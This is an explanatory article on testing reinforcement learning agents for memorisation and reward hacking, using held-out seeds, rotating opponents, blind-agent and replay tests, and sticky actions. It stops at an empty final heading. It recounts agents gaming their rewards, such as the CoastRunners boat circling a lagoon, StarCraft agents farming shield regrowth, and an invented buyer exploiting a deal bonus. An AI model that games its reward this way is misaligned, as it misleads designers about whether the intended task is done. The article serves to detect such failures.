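# Held-out seeds and rotating opponents as tests for memorisation and reward hacking in reinforcement learning

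## What seeds, opponents and reward hacking are

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program (the agent) acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a negotiation, and receives a number, the reward, for how well it does. One run from start to finish is an episode. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action, and in current work it is nearly always a neural network. During training the agent plays many episodes, and after each batch the training program adjusts the network to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Training continues until the average reward is high or the computing budget runs out. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer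 to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. Researchers now use the same method to teach language models mathematics, programming and, in recent experiments, haggling.

An agent can earn a high average reward in several ways. It may have learned a strategy that works in any game of the kind, memorised the right moves for the particular maps or hands it trained on, or found a weakness in its opponents or in the program that keeps score. The average doesn't distinguish between these, but researchers have two methods that do and that take fairly little work. One is to test the agent on versions of the game it has never played, generated from new random seeds. The other is to vary the opponents during training and test the agent against some it has never met. Using either method properly requires knowing what a seed is, and the word has at least three meanings.

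### Three meanings of "seed"

A seed is the starting number for a formula that computers use to produce random-looking numbers. The same seed always produces the same sequence. Reinforcement-learning experiments use these numbers at several points.

An environment seed is the number that determines a game's random features. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 video games in which the seed determines the layout of the map, the graphics, and where and when objects appear. A level is the specific situation that a seed produces. Two seeds can produce the same level. For example, a game whose only random feature is one card from a pack of 52 has 52 levels, however many seeds there are. Held-out seeds are those that the researcher keeps out of training and uses only for evaluation.

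An environment seed can affect more than the map. In the Procgen game Chaser, a new seed changes both the map and the enemies' moves. *RLiD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of FrozenLake, a walk across a slippery grid, in which each task's seed also decides when the agent slips, so repeated attempts at a task have the same pattern of slips.

The training seed fixes the randomness in the learning process, including the network's initial weights, the order in which it processes its data, and the actions it happens to try. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare the resulting differences between agents to nature and nurture. Agents trained with the same algorithm start with different weights, then grow further apart because they see different data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reported that this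 variation is large enough for even an average over several runs to mislead.

A third kind of seed, which matters only after training, controls the random choice of actions during evaluation. Most policies give each possible action a probability, and the researcher either samples an action from those probabilities or always takes the most probable one. With sampling, the same network can score differently on the same level from one attempt to the next, and fixing the seed makes the result repeatable. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, treats the two rules as two different policies, which they are unless one action is much more probable than the rest.

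Papers use the word "seed" for all of these. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, write "training seeds" for the environment seeds that their agents trained on. Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues (2026), in *TANDEM*, do the same, and use a separate "RNG seed" (for random number generator) to fix the initial weights and the rest of the learning process. When Cobbe and colleagues average over "4 seeds", they mean four training runs. Chen and colleagues use both senses in one paper. Their 512 test seeds are 512 puzzles, but their average over three seeds is an average over three trained networks. In *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026), a single seed sets the initial weights, the sampling of the data and the randomness of the evaluation.

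The confusion leads people to misjudge how much evidence an experiment provides. Suppose a researcher trains method A once and method B once, tests both networks on 100 held-out levels, finds A ahead, and reports a win "over 100 seeds". The result is good evidence that this A network beats this B network on unfamiliar levels, but almost no evidence that A would win again from different initial weights. If A had a lucky start, that luck would affect its results on all 100 levels.

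Saleh Abadi and colleagues ran this kind of experiment and described it correctly. They trained one policy per method, with the training RNG seed set from 42, on roughly 12,000 worlds from environment seeds 301 upward. Every score they report comes from environment seeds 201 to 300. They say that they used a fixed computing budget for many worlds rather than many training runs, and that their comparisons hold only for that one training seed.

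A related mistake is to test one network several times and count the results as if they came from several networks. Keshari compared two network designs on the Procgen game heist and scored the same trained networks on three random selections of held-out levels. The difference between the designs was statistically significant on one selection (p = 0.028) but not on another (p = 0.27). Procgen makes this selection at random unless the user fixes it, so a researcher could have got either result without knowing that the selection could be fixed. Keshari averages each network's three scores instead of counting them as independent results.

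Using a single seed for the whole experiment causes a subtler problem, which Patterson and colleagues illustrate with two agents whose networks differ in size. Both run with seed 0, but the larger network uses more random numbers for its initial weights. The two random sequences are therefore at different points when the program picks a starting position, and the agents start in different places. The difference in starting positions then affects the comparison between the networks. With separate seeds for agent and environment, both agents would face the same starts, and the researcher would need far fewer runs to see a real difference.

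### Memorisation and reward hacking

Memorisation means scoring well by recalling what worked on particular training levels rather than learning a rule that works on new ones. Simulated games make this easy. Zhang and colleagues observed that a simulator is a fixed program whose only randomness comes from its seed, so an agent that trains long enough on one seed will memorise it.

They tested this on a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They divided the possible states into bins and multiplied the reward in some bins by a random factor, so the changes followed no pattern. Agents trained on a single environment seed still learned the altered rewards. With 100 seeds, each with its own random factors, the agents could not memorise them all and learned the true reward instead, except when the random factors covered every bin and left no true reward to learn.

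Cobbe and colleagues produced a more deceptive case by training agents on a fixed sequence of Procgen levels. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the levels came in random order, the agents showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. These experiments are from 2018 and 2020, but the problem persists. In Keshari's 2026 runs on heist, agents trained for longer scored well above random play on their training levels but no better than random play on held-out ones.

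Reward hacking means getting a high reward without achieving what the designer wanted. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task. Dharna and colleagues distinguish hacks in which the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing from hacks in which the agent exploits a gap in the environment, such as a bug in the simulator. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, since the scoring rule and the environment together define the task.

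People confuse memorisation with reward hacking because both produce misleadingly high scores. An agent that has memorised its training levels does what the designer wanted on those levels. A reward-hacking agent scores well without doing what the designer wanted, even in training, and its trick may work just as well on levels it has never seen.

Memorisation always depends on particular levels, but reward hacks can depend on very different things, as three older cases retold by Dharna and colleagues show. In 2016 researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there indefinitely, catching fire and crashing into other boats, and scored about 20 percent above the human average. This hack depended on the level, because the agent would probably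 not have learned it if the targets had been in slightly different places or there had been no lagoon.

In a 2019 set of StarCraft battles, agents earned reward for damaging enemy units and their shields. Units of one enemy race, the Protoss, regrow their shields, so the agents learned to leave them alive, wait for the shields to recover, and attack again. Changing the map would not have stopped this, but switching to an enemy without regrowing shields would have.

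The third case is NetHack, a game in which the player must descend through a dungeon, fetch an amulet and return. The game generates a new dungeon each time, so there is no fixed map to memorise. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters, because kills added points and almost no agent had a realistic chance of finishing the game. The fault was in the scoring, so it was present in every dungeon. Newer systems still have these problems, and Dharna and colleagues argue that the abilities of large language models can make them worse.

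### Four buyers with the same score

All of these failures can occur together in an invented bargaining game. Researchers also currently train language models to bargain. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained models to haggle against one fixed opponent, with each side's price limit hidden from the other. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller that divides its messages among several buyers with hidden budgets, then tested it on unfamiliar budget distributions and negotiating styles.

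The invented game is simpler. The agent in training is a buyer who bargains with a seller over one item for up to five rounds. The environment seed sets two valuations, what the item is worth to the buyer and the least the seller will accept. Neither side sees the other's valuation. The seller opens with an asking price, and in each round the buyer can make an offer, accept the current price or walk away. The designer wants the buyer to earn as much as possible, so the reward is the buyer's valuation minus the price, or zero if there is no deal. If the buyer's valuation is 80 and the seller's is 50, a deal at 60 earns the buyer 20. If the valuations are swapped, no price suits both sides and the buyer should walk away.

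The training set-up has two flaws. The training seller always drops its price in round three to just above its own valuation, whatever the buyer has done. The scoring program also has a bug that adds a fixed bonus for any signed deal, even if the buyer pays more than the item is worth to it.

Four buyers come out of training with the same average score.

- The memoriser has stored, for each environment seed it trained on, the lowest offer that the seller accepted. It recognises the situation from its own valuation and the seller's opening price, and repeats the offer.
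- The clock-watcher turns down everything for two rounds and takes the price in round three if it is below its own valuation.
- The bargainer opens low, works out from the seller's replies roughly where the seller's limit lies, and walks away when no good deal is possible.
- The signer accepts the first price it hears, every time. It often overpays, and the bonus more than makes up for it.

Only the bargainer has learned what the designer wanted, and the training score cannot pick it out.

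New environment seeds with the same seller should expose the memoriser. It has no stored offer for an unfamiliar pair of valuations, so its score should fall. The clock-watcher's score should not fall, since the seller still gives way in round three whatever the valuations are.

To expose the clock-watcher, the researcher has to test it against a held-out opponent, one that the agent never faced in training. This could be a seller that holds firm to the end, or one that makes its best offer in round one and then hardens. A lower score against the new seller does not by itself prove that the buyer had been relying on the old seller's habits. The memoriser may also do badly, because its stored offers are the ones that the old seller accepted, and even the bargainer may earn less, because a tougher seller leaves less to win.

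Researchers can also remove some of an opponent's weaknesses before training starts. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer against a language-model seller that could mistakenly go below its own cost. Their environment intercepts any such reply, so the buyer cannot learn to seek out these mistakes.

The signer should pass both tests, because the bonus arrives on every seed and with every seller, as long as someone signs. Comparing its reward with the prices in its contracts would expose the problem, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* accordingly recommends logging measures of the real task separately from the training reward. Similar behaviour has appeared in practice without any bug. Bergemann and colleagues used a reward that did not distinguish a sensible decision to walk away from an irrational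 acceptance. Reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent then produced what Bergemann and colleagues summarised as learning to "close the deal". More negotiations ended in a deal, but the models lost part of the gain in bargaining profit from an earlier stage of training.

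## Checking whether the game can be won by rote

Testing an agent on held-out seeds is only worthwhile if the new levels require something that the old ones did not. In some widely used games, one list of moves wins nearly every episode, so an agent can score well without reacting to anything. It is better to check for this before a long training run, and the checks take fairly little compute. A researcher can train an agent that sees nothing, replay the moves of a single winning run, or scramble the rewards and see whether the agent learns them anyway.

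### Training an agent that cannot see

An open-loop policy sees only the time step, so it cannot react to what happens. In a game with a fixed start and no randomness, the best open-loop policy is as good as any policy can be, because the start and the moves so far determine the current position and looking at the screen adds no information. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2023) used this fact in *SMACv2* to measure how much a game's randomness matters, since it matters little if open-loop policies win.

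The test goes like this:

1. Replace everything the agent observes with the time step. In a team game, also give each agent a number that identifies it.
2. Leave the reward, the learning algorithm and the training budget alone, and train.
3. Train a normal agent in the same way. Compare the two scores with each other and with the random floor, the score of an agent that acts at random.

If the blind agent does about as well as the normal one, the normal agent's score is no evidence that it can react to anything. If the blind agent does no better than random play, that is evidence that the game can't be won by rote, but its strength depends on how thoroughly the training searched for a blind solution.

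Ellis and colleagues applied the test to the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), then perhaps the most popular benchmark for teams of learning agents. In each of its 14 maps, every agent controls one army unit, and the team fights an army run by the game's built-in AI. The unit types and starting positions on each map never change. With a learning algorithm called MAPPO, blind teams did as well as normal teams on four of the maps. On some others they did clearly worse but still won often. On the map 2c_vs_64zg, the blind MAPPO team learned nothing, but a blind team trained with a different algorithm, QMIX, did well. The MAPPO result alone might have suggested that this map couldn't be won by rote. Blind teams failed under both algorithms on only four maps.

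These teams still had some information about the enemy. SMAC gives each agent a list of its currently available actions, which includes an attack only when the target is within range. Ellis and colleagues left this list in place for their open-loop agents, so the agents could in effect attack whenever an enemy came close enough. Anyone repeating the test should look for leaks of this kind. The result is still damaging for SMAC, because a team that needs to know only the timestep and which enemies are in range isn't doing much of the coordination the benchmark was supposed to measure.

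Ellis and colleagues ran a second check on agents that had already trained normally. QMIX learns to estimate how much reward the team will still collect, and they trained a new network to reproduce those estimates with every feature of the battle hidden. On the map corridor, its typical error was about 8 percent of the average estimate, compared with 4 percent when nothing was hidden. Yet corridor is one of the four maps that no blind team learned to win. Agents evidently can't always win a battle from the clock even when its course can be predicted that way, so training blind teams directly is the better test.

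SMACv2, the replacement for the SMAC benchmark, picks unit types and starting positions at random for each episode and gives units their true sight and attack ranges. An open-loop version of MAPPO failed to learn a good policy on any of the benchmark's 15 maps, including those where normal teams won often.

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) later found the same weakness elsewhere, even in agents that were not given the time step. In MaBrax, where several agents each control part of a simulated robot's body, agents with no input still earned non-trivial rewards on a range of robots. Tessera and colleagues also built a game in which four agents choose actions and score by predicting each other's choices. Blind agents scored 8.9 to 9.2, and agents that could see scored 9.6 to 10.0. The game had no map to memorise, but the agents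 had learned together and settled into fixed routines that were easy to predict. When scripted players replaced two of the four, scores for every kind of agent fell to between 4.0 and 4.8. Blind agents also failed when they trained from the start with scripted partners who began each episode at a random point in their routine, while agents with memory learned to work out where in the routine their partners were.

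*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) is a later, broader audit that tests whether agents with memory beat agents that see only the present moment in 37 team scenarios. They did so reliably in 16, including all 12 StarCraft-style maps but none of the 16 layouts of the cooking game Overcooked. This comparison doesn't test whether a blind agent can win. An agent without memory still reacts to what it sees, so the Overcooked result doesn't show that a fixed routine would work there. A network with memory can count steps, which is all an open-loop policy needs, so the StarCraft result doesn't rule out rote play.

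The invented bargaining game shows the use and limits of the blind test. The signer accepts the first price every time, which makes it an open-loop policy. A blind agent could learn to do the same and would score as well as the bargainer, which would lead the researcher to the bonus bug before any long training run. The clock-watcher is harder to find this way. A blind buyer that always accepts in round three pays just over the seller's valuation, even when the item is worth less to the buyer. If both valuations come from the same range, its gains and losses roughly cancel. The clock-watcher also compares the price with its own valuation, and that one comparison raises the score from about zero to nearly perfect. A game can therefore pass the blind test and still be beatable by a policy that uses little of what it observes.

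### Replaying a winning run

The replay test needs no further training once there is one good episode, which a person can play if necessary. The tester saves the actions from that episode and replays them in new episodes whatever happens, first on the original environment seed and then on, say, 100 others.

If the replay loses on its own seed, something other than that seed is affecting the game, and the researcher should find out what. If it wins on its own seed, the seed fixes everything that matters, including the opponents' replies to those moves. That isn't necessarily a flaw (Procgen's levels work this way), but an agent could then store one list of moves per seed. If the replay also wins on most other seeds, the levels don't differ enough to require different moves. Losing on the other seeds is weaker evidence that they do, because some other list of moves might work on all of them.

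*UniMASK* (2022) reports that in the MuJoCo control tasks, a standard set of simulated robots, a small network that had completely overfitted to a single recorded run still earned fairly good rewards. The researchers switched to a maze with a random start and goal, where memorising one run led to extremely poor scores.

The best-known case is older and comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets programs play dozens of games written for the Atari 2600. The console had no source of random numbers, so almost every game started in the same state and the same moves always led to the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this. It stores every sequence of moves it has tried in a branching tree, along with the rewards that followed. It needs to try each branch only once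 because the result never changes. It then works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best sequence so far and replays it, with an occasional random move in case that leads somewhere better. The Brute learns nothing about what the pictures on the screen mean, yet in 2015 Bellemare and colleagues reported that it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

The remedy that Machado and colleagues proposed is called sticky actions. At every time step there is a 25 percent chance that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If a memorised sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that all 20 changes happen on time is 0.75 to the power 20, or about 0.3 percent. An agent that watches the screen can correct for the delay. Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN, a neural-network method that does watch the screen,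 after 50 million frames of play:

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute's scores collapsed and DQN's barely changed. The Freeway row also shows that a failed search doesn't prove a game can't be won by rote. The Brute scored almost nothing there even without sticky actions, although the game was then deterministic and replaying the moves from one of DQN's games would have reproduced its score of about 32 points exactly.

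Researchers had first tried other kinds of randomness, such as beginning each test episode with a random number of steps in which the agent does nothing, or starting from random points in a human's game. Machado and colleagues objected that the game is still deterministic after the start, so methods like the Brute continue to do well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones does break memorised sequences, but it can also ruin good play. In Q*bert, for example, a single wrong jump can send the player off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can let go of the joystick before it reaches the edge. Sticky actions still slightly hurt agents that don't rely on memorised sequences. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a software framework that turns sticky actions on by default, found that they usually lower the scores of DQN and a successor called Rainbow, though Rainbow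 stays ahead.

### Scrambling the rewards

An agent that looks at the screen may still be memorising, because it can recognise which level it is in and recall what worked there. Neither of the tests above detects this, but training with random rewards can show how much an agent is able to memorise in this way.

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) used mazes in which some objects give positive reward and others negative. In the training mazes, the sign of each object's reward was flipped with some probability, while the held-out mazes kept their true rewards. The environment seed determined the flips, so a given training maze always had the same ones. At a probability of one half, an object's appearance in the training mazes gives no clue to whether it is good or bad, so an agent can score well there only by memorising each maze.

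The best possible score was 2.1 in every maze. These are the results for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, on the simplest mazes:

| Training levels | True rewards: training | True rewards: held-out | Random rewards: training | Random rewards: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

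With up to 1,000 mazes, the agents learned the random rewards almost perfectly. Even with 10,000, they scored 1.2, whereas an untrained agent would score below zero.

Agents trained on 1,000 ordinary mazes scored 2.0 on held-out ones, so they had learned a rule rather than just memorised the mazes, although the same network had the capacity to memorise all 1,000. The random-reward test measures what an agent could memorise given its network, training time and number of levels. If the agent can fit random rewards, a high training score on the real game could come from memorisation or from a rule, and only a test on held-out levels can show which. If it can't, a near-perfect score on the real game must come at least partly from a rule.

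The network's design affects whether an agent memorises or generalises. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues also tried a plainer network that, unlike a convolutional one, doesn't assume an object means the same thing wherever it appears. Both networks scored 2.1 in training on 100 ordinary mazes, but on held-out mazes the convolutional one scored 1.2 and the plainer one 0.9. A bigger convolutional network matched or beat the plainer one at memorising 10,000 random mazes and still did better on unfamiliar ordinary mazes, so the capacity to memorise is a poor predictor of whether an agent will do so.

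Scrambling the rewards has to change what the agent should do. It may not in the pole-balancing experiments of Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, because an agent that finds any source of positive reward, even a random one, gains by keeping the pole up longer, which is the original goal. An agent can therefore learn the random rewards and still score well on the true ones. The mazes don't have this problem, because flipping a reward's sign turns an object to collect into one to avoid.

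### Why memorising pays

An agent that trains on ten mazes needs to notice only enough detail to tell them apart, and can then recall the best route through each. Learning to solve mazes in general would earn no more reward in training and may take longer.

The number that matters is how many levels the agent practises on, which can be far fewer than the game seems to offer. Cobbe and colleagues designed their fixed-sequence experiment with Procgen to imitate how agents train on Atari. Every episode began on the same first level, finishing a level led to the next, and any failure ended the episode. The sequence could go on indefinitely, but agents rarely got beyond the 20th level in any game. They replayed the earliest levels every time, so their skill at those levels did not carry over when the levels came in random order. The number of levels an agent needs depends on the game and can be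 in the thousands.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give a deeper reason. They imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in any zoo where it is placed. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 percent of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which always gives the right answer if the robot reads it correctly. The robot can learn to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so the map beats the windows in every one of them and reinforcement learning will favour it. In a new zoo the robot may misread the map, and if it reads fewer than 95 percent of new maps correctly, it would have done better to look through the windows.

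The map contains all the information the robot needs, so in the usual sense nothing is hidden. What the robot lacks is knowledge of how to interpret an unfamiliar map, and its training zoos are consistent with many interpretations. Ghosh and colleagues treat each one as a different possible environment. At test time the agent is in one of them and can't tell which. If D stands for what the agent saw in training, M for a possible environment and J for the average score of a policy π, then the score to expect on new levels is

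J(π) = Σ P(M | D) × J(π in M),

where the sum runs over all the environments that training has not ruled out. Reinforcement learning on the training levels maximises something else, the score on those levels alone. A policy that is best there can be arbitrarily bad by this formula.

Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN to label pictures of clothing. The agent guesses an image's label until it gets it right, losing a point for each wrong guess. When the trained agent guessed wrong on a new image, it repeated that guess at every later step. An agent that tried its second choice next, then its third, had the same training score but did better on new images. The first guess is always right on training images, so training never rewards the agent for learning what to do after a mistake.

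Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure that an image is a shirt and thinks it is a coat if not. Guessing "shirt" first and then "coat" takes 1.1 guesses on average. Always guessing "shirt" takes one guess 90 percent of the time but never finishes in the other 10 percent. Ghosh and colleagues also worked out the best strategy for an agent that can't remember its earlier guesses, which is to choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its confidence in that label. In this example, the agent should guess "shirt" three times in four, and it takes 1.6 guesses on average.

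The same thing can happen in a full game. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a standard agent on 50 levels of Procgen's Maze, its score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from. They also trained four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalised each for differing from the group. With 200 training levels, this beat the standard method on new levels in three of four games and tied in the other. They point out that their argument doesn't apply when one policy is best in every environment the agent might be in, because it then doesn't matter which one the agent is in, and ordinary training can find that policy.

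### Why noise does not replace new levels

Sticky actions thoroughly defeated the Brute, but they add noise only within an episode. The level stays the same, so an agent can still memorise it. New environment seeds add variety between episodes.

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues used the same mazes to test whether noise prevents or exposes memorisation. They first added noise during training, using sticky actions at 25 percent, random starting positions within each maze, or both. Scores on held-out mazes improved a little, but the agents still learned the random rewards almost perfectly. The researchers then trained agents without noise and added it only when testing them on their training mazes. The agents that had memorised kept their high scores. An agent trained on 10 mazes did far worse on new mazes than one trained on 10,000, but on their training mazes the two scored nearly the same at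 every level of stickiness.

Sticky actions defeat the Brute because it stores a list of moves, and one delayed move makes the rest of the list wrong. A neural network that has memorised a maze stores something closer to a map. A repeated action puts the agent a square or so off course, but it is still in a maze it has memorised, so it carries on from there. Cobbe and colleagues make the same objection to sticky actions in Atari, where agents still encounter nearly identical situations however often their actions are repeated.

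Variety between episodes can discourage memorisation even without randomness within them. In Procgen, the seed determines the level and nothing random happens during play, yet agents trained on enough levels learn to play unfamiliar ones.

Some noise is part of the level because the seed fixes it. In Chen and colleagues' FrozenLake tasks, the seed fixes the slips as well as the map, so an agent can learn both. Replaying a successful run on its own seed will reveal this, because the replay will succeed every time even though the game is supposed to be slippery. For these reasons, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues recommend keeping training and test levels separate even when the game is noisy.

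## Choosing training seeds and keeping test seeds apart

Once a game has passed the checks for rote play, the researcher has to decide how many levels to train the agent on and which to keep back for testing. An agent trained on too few levels memorises them, and the researcher won't notice the memorisation if the test levels overlap with the training levels.

### How many levels to train on

The best-known measurements come from CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns reward, so the score is simply the percentage of levels solved. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and trained one more agent that got a new random level in every episode. Every agent practised for 256 million time steps, so those with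 fewer levels saw each level more often. These are the averages over five training runs, for a small three-layer network from early Atari research and a deeper one called IMPALA:

| Training levels | Small network: training | Small network: held-out | Deeper network: training | Deeper network: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
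| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly every training level but only two thirds of new ones. The difference between these two average solve rates is the generalisation gap. With 4,000 training levels, the deeper network had almost no gap, while the small one still had a gap of about 12 points.

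The number also depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent sees only the squares around it, 16,000 training mazes still left a gap of 12 points (99.2 against 87.5), which disappeared only at 128,000. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins, the training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the later rise to the mixture of easy and hard levels, which works as a kind of curriculum once the agent starts learning skills that carry over between training levels. A falling training score is therefore not a reason to stop adding levels.

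A year later, Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 16 Procgen games with 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. In some games the gap was small only because the agents also did badly on their training levels. Cobbe and colleagues recommend comparing algorithms with 500 training levels at the hard setting and 200 at the easy one. They chose 500 because agents are just beginning to generalise at about that point, which leaves room for a better algorithm to score higher. For the same reason, 500 levels are too few for somebody who wants the best possible agent.

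These experiments are from 2019 and 2020, and nobody has since found a number of training levels that suits every game. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained small agents on 64 maps, while Chen and colleagues drew puzzles from a pool of 65,535 seeds. It is safer to measure how training and held-out scores change with the number of levels in the game being studied. The researcher fixes the training budget, trains agents on, for example, 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400 levels, and keeps adding levels until the two scores meet. When a program generates the levels, extra ones add almost no computation, because the agent plays the same number of steps either way.

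If the supply of levels is unlimited, the agent can train on a new one every episode, so it has no repeated levels to memorise and its training score already measures performance on new levels. The CoinRun agent trained this way saw about 2 million levels out of 2^32 possible seeds, so a random test seed had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of having appeared in training. Cobbe and colleagues still prefer a fixed training set for comparing methods, because some settings help an agent learn faster from unlimited levels without helping it generalise better from a limited number.

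### What a fixed set of levels can guarantee

The idea of judging every policy on the same list of random situations is older than deep reinforcement learning. Ng and Jordan (2000) proposed it in *PEGASUS* as a way to search for good policies in a simulator. Their method draws the simulator's random numbers before the game begins. A scenario is a starting state plus a list of these numbers, each between 0 and 1. To decide whether an event with a probability of one third happens, the simulator takes the next number on the list and checks whether it is below one third. A given policy therefore always gets the same score on a given scenario. The method draws m scenarios and looks for the policy with the highest average score across them. Training on a fixed set of environment seeds does the same thing in any game where the seed determines everything that is random.

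The winning policy may just have been lucky on those m levels. We can bound how lucky it is likely to have been if there are finitely many policies to choose from, all returns lie between 0 and 1, and the m levels are independent random draws.

1. Take one policy, chosen before anyone drew the levels. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its average on the m levels differs from its true average by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²).
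2. Now take a whole class of policies, Π, containing |Π| of them. The probability that at least one is off by more than ε is at most |Π| times as large.
3. Set that probability equal to δ and solve for ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of every policy in the class is then at most

√( ln(2|Π|/δ) / (2m) ).

Suppose a designer can build a policy by choosing 100 yes-or-no settings, so |Π| = 2^100, and take δ = 0.05. With 200 training levels, the error is at most about 0.43, so a policy with a perfect training score could have a true score of only 0.57. With 10,000 training levels, the error is at most about 0.06. Held-out levels are more useful because a policy chosen without reference to them counts as a class of one in the same formula, so 200 of them are enough to limit the error to about 0.10.

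Ng and Jordan's theorem also covers infinite classes of policies. For games with two actions, they replace the number of policies with the class's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of states on which the policies can produce every possible combination of the two actions. The number of scenarios needed depends on this dimension and on how far ahead rewards matter, but not on how large or complicated the game is.

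For neural networks, limits of this kind are far too loose to be useful. The smaller of Reveron-Fonseca's two basic networks has only 2,919 adjustable numbers. At 32 bits each, they allow up to 2^93,408 different policies. With 10,000 levels, the formula then gives a maximum error of 1.8, although scores only run from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take more than 3 million levels. Yet the deeper CoinRun network, which is far larger, had a gap of less than 2 percentage points after training on 4,000 levels.

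The limit is loose because it has to hold for every setting of the network's weights, including settings that memorise the training levels and that training may never reach. Any limit derived only from the class of policies has this problem, because a network that learns a general rule may be just as able to memorise, as the mazes with random rewards showed. The formula is still useful because it also shows what happens when developers use a test set too often.

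### Dividing the seeds

Researchers usually divide their levels into three groups. The agent learns from the training levels. The validation levels are for choices made along the way, such as the learning rate or which saved version of the network (a checkpoint) to keep. The test levels are for the final result. The order of work is what makes this effective:

1. Generate the three groups before training anything.
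2. Train on the training levels only, saving a checkpoint at regular intervals.
3. Score the checkpoints on the validation levels and keep the best.
4. Write down the final analysis, including which agents to compare, how, and how large a difference would count as a success.
5. Run the chosen agents on the test levels once and report the result, whatever it is.

Validation levels can't double as test levels, because the highest of many noisy scores is probably partly due to luck. Suppose 30 checkpoints would each solve 60 percent of all possible levels. On 32 validation levels, each score would have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the best of 30 independent scores would average about 78 percent. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but the selected checkpoint's validation score is still too high on average.

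Reveron-Fonseca followed these steps unusually strictly in studying why agents with memory beat agents without it at finding a ball on a small grid where they can see only the squares in front of them. The study used 64 training maps, 32 validation maps and 64 test maps throughout development, then a sealed set of 64 more. For each agent, the checkpoint that did best on the validation maps played every sealed map four times. Reveron-Fonseca committed the analysis before opening the sealed set. The software recorded a fingerprint of that analysis when the set was opened, and it blocks anyone from opening the set again with a different analysis.

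On the sealed maps, agents with memory succeeded 95.0 percent of the time. Agents without memory succeeded 91.7 percent of the time if they were told the time step and 65.1 percent if they weren't. Most of the apparent advantage of memory therefore came from being able to count steps. The ordinary test maps had already led to the same conclusion, with a gap of 4.9 points between the agents with memory and those told the time step, compared with 3.3 on the sealed maps. Keeping maps sealed for months would therefore have added little in this case, although nobody could have known that without a sealed set to check against. Reveron-Fonseca later ran two more kinds of agent on the opened maps and rightly labelled those results exploratory, since the test set was no longer fresh.

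### Different seeds, same level

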